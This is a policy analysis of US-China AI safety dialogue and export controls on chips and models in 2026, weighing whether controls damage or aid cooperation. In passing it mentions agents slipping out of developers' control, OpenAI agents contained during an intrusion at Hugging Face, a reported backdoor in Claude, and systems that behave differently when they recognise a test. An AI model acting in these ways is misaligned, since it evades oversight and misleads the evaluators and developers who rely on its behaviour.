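If Greer's description of New York is complete, China agreed to discuss AI in 2026 without the subject it had pressed in 2024. One possible reason is that the chips on offer had become less attractive. Around the May summit, Washington approved H200 purchases by about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any when Fudan University published its analysis later that month. According to the analysis, the American testing requirement had heightened Chinese fears of tampering. On 20 November, Bessent was still describing a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. He also said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence.

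### How controls could damage cooperation

After the Geneva meeting, a commentary in Global Times called it an "unrealistic fantasy" to suppress China and still expect it to cooperate through dialogue. As evidence of American suppression, it cited a rule Washington was then considering on exports of closed models such as ChatGPT. That complaint is harder to make now that China has itself proposed export controls on models.

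Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a more careful argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), published on 3 September. Xiao criticizes Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without publishing an agenda. Xiao thinks the main obstacles are political and advises both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Both had ignored this advice by late November.

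Export controls can also discourage developers from reporting safety information fully. Suppose a Chinese developer loses control of an agent while training it on restricted Nvidia servers. A full report would help American defenders, but it would also give US officials evidence about the servers. China's draft could create a similar problem in China, because a developer that reports how well its system finds software vulnerabilities may give the commerce ministry grounds to restrict the system.

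Distrust makes even ordinary security warnings hard to interpret. Xiao writes that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Whether or not the finding was sound, an American reader could easily see it as a move in the technology dispute.

A more practical drawback is that a strict ban on releasing model weights would deprive foreign defenders of useful tools. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents during the July intrusion at Hugging Face. The draft stops well short of such a ban, so this is mainly an argument against making it stricter.

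Some Americans share the Chinese concern. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group argues that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

Chips are a poor test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks, at least for now, because the stalled H200 sales do not show whether either government would report a dangerous failure. Fudan University, however, treats chips as the most consequential and easily verified test.

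### Rivals have kept the two apart before

The Cold War is the best evidence that safety talks can continue under export controls. From about 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. During those decades, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline, banned most nuclear tests and promised to report nuclear accidents to each other, none of which required either side to help the other build better weapons.

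The comparison is imperfect because Soviet weapons designers did not depend on American parts, while Chinese AI companies badly want American computing power. Chinese negotiators therefore have a reason to bring up chips in any discussion of AI, which Soviet negotiators mostly lacked in talks about nuclear accidents.

American export controls have also applied to safety work. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Loral engineers helped investigate and sent their findings to the Chinese without a licence. US officials objected that advice on making a rocket more reliable could also improve missiles, and Loral paid $14 million in 2002 to settle the case. American and Chinese nuclear laboratories had meanwhile begun working together on safeguarding nuclear material, but stopped in the late 1990s amid accusations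 that China had stolen US weapon designs.

AI testing could face the same problem. US rules generally exempt published information, and the Chinese draft would ease exports for joint research and international standards, so officials could easily compare many testing methods. Unpublished attack methods and tools that find vulnerabilities are more likely to need permission. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) would leave out the most sensitive material anyway, including the prompts that testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data and specialised knowledge of biology.

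Several American experts want to keep the talks narrow for this reason. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. At a Brookings event ten days before the draft came out, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie said such exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. One of his examples was how to test a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reported that James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because negotiators lack the data for it.

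Technical cooperation on safety may work. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the results similar to his company's. Researchers in the two countries therefore have results they can compare, even if their governments disagree about chips.

But complete separation is unlikely. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, argued after the Geneva talks that governments cannot fully isolate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. Beijing has closed safety channels before to show displeasure. It cancelled military talks and suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the US House speaker visited Taiwan, and it suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. It is not known to have closed a channel over chip controls. The United States introduced its sweeping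 chip rule in October 2022, and five weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks.

### Could controls help?

Some American supporters of chip controls think pressure makes China more willing to cooperate. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire calls for a dialogue limited to safety, alongside a "maximum pressure" campaign on chips. Before the May summit, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States and thought tighter controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He expected that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and fear getting caught if they broke an agreement.

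Anthropic gives a different reason for wanting a wide US lead. In a memo that Domino Theory summarises, it argued that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressed to release products with less testing, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, but the effect it describes is plausible. Bessent said in May that he did not think the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were far ahead.

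The American lead has been shrinking, however. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models were about 3 percent behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 9 percent in May, according to China Daily. Benchmarks are an imperfect measure of how many months ahead the United States is, and McGuire would blame the narrowing on loopholes in the controls. Still, China agreed to the AI Dialogue when it was closer to the United States than it had been in the spring, roughly the opposite of what he thought necessary. He could reply that he didn't mean an agreement to exchange views.

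Pressure could also backfire. Chinese leaders who thought they were losing badly might rush AI development or hide more of it, and an American government with a two-year lead would have little reason to accept limits on its own models.

Controls could also help regardless of whether either country is ahead, because both governments want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and terrorists, and both have begun to use export controls on models partly for that purpose. In May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to ensure non-state actors "don't get a hold of these models". By September, his possible topics for dialogue included the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

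China's draft would ban exports of AI that writes and varies malicious code. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, describes the American approach as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials use export controls to decide which models the public may use. The June order against Anthropic is the only known formal case, but both countries have moved towards checking powerful models before release. The draft also uses the same compute threshold as several American rules.

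In principle, the two governments' checks could reinforce each other. If Beijing holds back a model that can hack into banks while an American company publishes a similar one, China's restraint achieves very little, and the same is true in reverse. Each government therefore has a reason to care about the other's rules, and a common set of tests would help both decide which models to hold back.

The two governments can present export controls as a joint effort only for dangers that both see from third parties. The US government feared that Chinese military intelligence, among others, would use Anthropic's models, and a shared list of dangerous capabilities will not resolve that fear. Chip controls are even harder to present as a joint effort because their main purpose is to limit what China can build.

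### The fear of a bad bargain

American critics mainly worry that the talks will weaken export controls. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened existing controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. He also doubted that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce would constrain China. Singer, who is much more hopeful about dialogue, also rejects any exchange of "chips for safety".

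Trading Nvidia chips for a Chinese promise to test AI models more carefully would be lopsided. Chinese buyers could use the chips for years after delivery, even if their government quietly stopped honouring the promise, and American officials would find it hard to prove that it had.

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, now thinks the chip controls have failed and that Washington should consider loosening them in return for a safety pact. He told The Wire China that he had supported the controls in January 2023 because he thought they might keep China from building the most advanced AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports part of his view, arguing that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

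If the controls have failed, why would Beijing make concessions to have them removed? Mallaby could answer that they do China a lot of harm without achieving what Washington wanted, which would make them ideal to trade away. That answer is weaker if the controls still slow Chinese developers, as the evidence from DeepSeek and Moonshot suggests. The United States would then be giving up something valuable for a promise it could not verify.

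Supporters of narrow talks reply to the critics that officials who only compare testing methods and exchange warnings don't need to trade concessions. The events of 2026 partly support this. No published agreement from the talks loosens a chip control, and Washington tightened its controls in November. But the critics can point to June, when the administration held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms to avoid friction with Beijing. A concession like that would never appear in the text of an AI agreement, so leaving chips off the agenda cannot entirely prevent such concessions.

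### What the sequence of events proves

New restrictions and accusations have repeatedly come shortly before a step towards cooperation on AI.

| Restriction or accusation | Next step on AI | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| US tightens chip controls, 17 October 2023 | Biden and Xi agree to AI talks, 15 November 2023 | 29 |
| US accuses six Chinese firms of copying models, 8 September 2026 | AI talks in New York, 20 September 2026 | 12 |
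| China publishes the draft, 16 October 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | 34 |
| US tightens chip controls, 16 November 2026 | The same Shenzhen meeting | 3 |

Xi met Trump despite the last restriction, the November rule. Under that rule, data centres anywhere in the world need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

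The September agreement came almost four years after the first major US chip controls. China published its own draft controls three weeks after the agreement, and neither side withdrew from the AI Dialogue. These events rule out the strongest version of the Chinese argument, that a government under export controls will not talk about safety.

The dates cannot prove that controls are harmless. What the two governments have agreed so far requires little of either, and officials might have agreed on more if they had trusted each other. No separate session of the AI Dialogue in November has been confirmed, which is consistent with Xiao's warning about restrictions on the eve of talks, but a crowded summit schedule would explain it just as well.

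The dates also don't prove that controls led China to join the talks, because more capable models probably contributed to both the restrictions and the talks. Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both countries in 2026, and officials alarmed by a technology may want both to keep it from a rival and to discuss it with that rival. Controls and talks would then appear together even if neither affected the other.

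The Chinese columnist Chen Xia's forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In July he expected the September talks to produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on export controls, Asia Times reported. He also predicted that Washington's effort to contain China would become more obvious after the US midterm elections in early November. The chip rule followed within two weeks of the vote, although a scandal at Nvidia could also explain its timing. The incident channel could still prove more useful than Chen expected, but nobody has yet used it publicly.

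### Could the talks cover model controls?

Neither government is known to have proposed since 16 October that the AI Dialogue discuss the draft or model controls in general, though either could have done so privately. Bessent's 10 November agenda, as The Straits Times reported it, came closest. It included an exchange of methods for testing models before release, but no common rules on what to do with a model that fails.

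A commentator quoted in CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* said that in an ideal world the United States and China would agree on common standards for pre-release testing and "set red lines for the most advanced open models".

Red lines on open models would mainly constrain China, because the leading American companies keep their best models closed. CTV News reports that Chinese models account for about 60 percent of US companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against these cheaper competitors. Beijing would have good reason to suspect that an American proposal to restrict open models was partly meant to protect American companies' market share. This is presumably one reason MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy out of the talks.

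A rule based on what a model can do would be fairer. For example, both governments could agree that no developer should publish the weights of a model that lets an unskilled user carry out a serious attack on a power grid, and that a closed model with the same ability needs strong safeguards before customers can use it through an API. Such a rule would restrict developers in both countries. The two governments would still have to agree on a test and trust each other's results, which is much more than they have agreed to so far.

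As an easier first step, the two governments could list the kinds of safety test results and incident reports that officials and companies may exchange without an export licence. They could also promise not to use voluntary reports as evidence in export cases. Washington would find that promise hard to make, because an honest Chinese report might contain the information about chips that US investigators are looking for.
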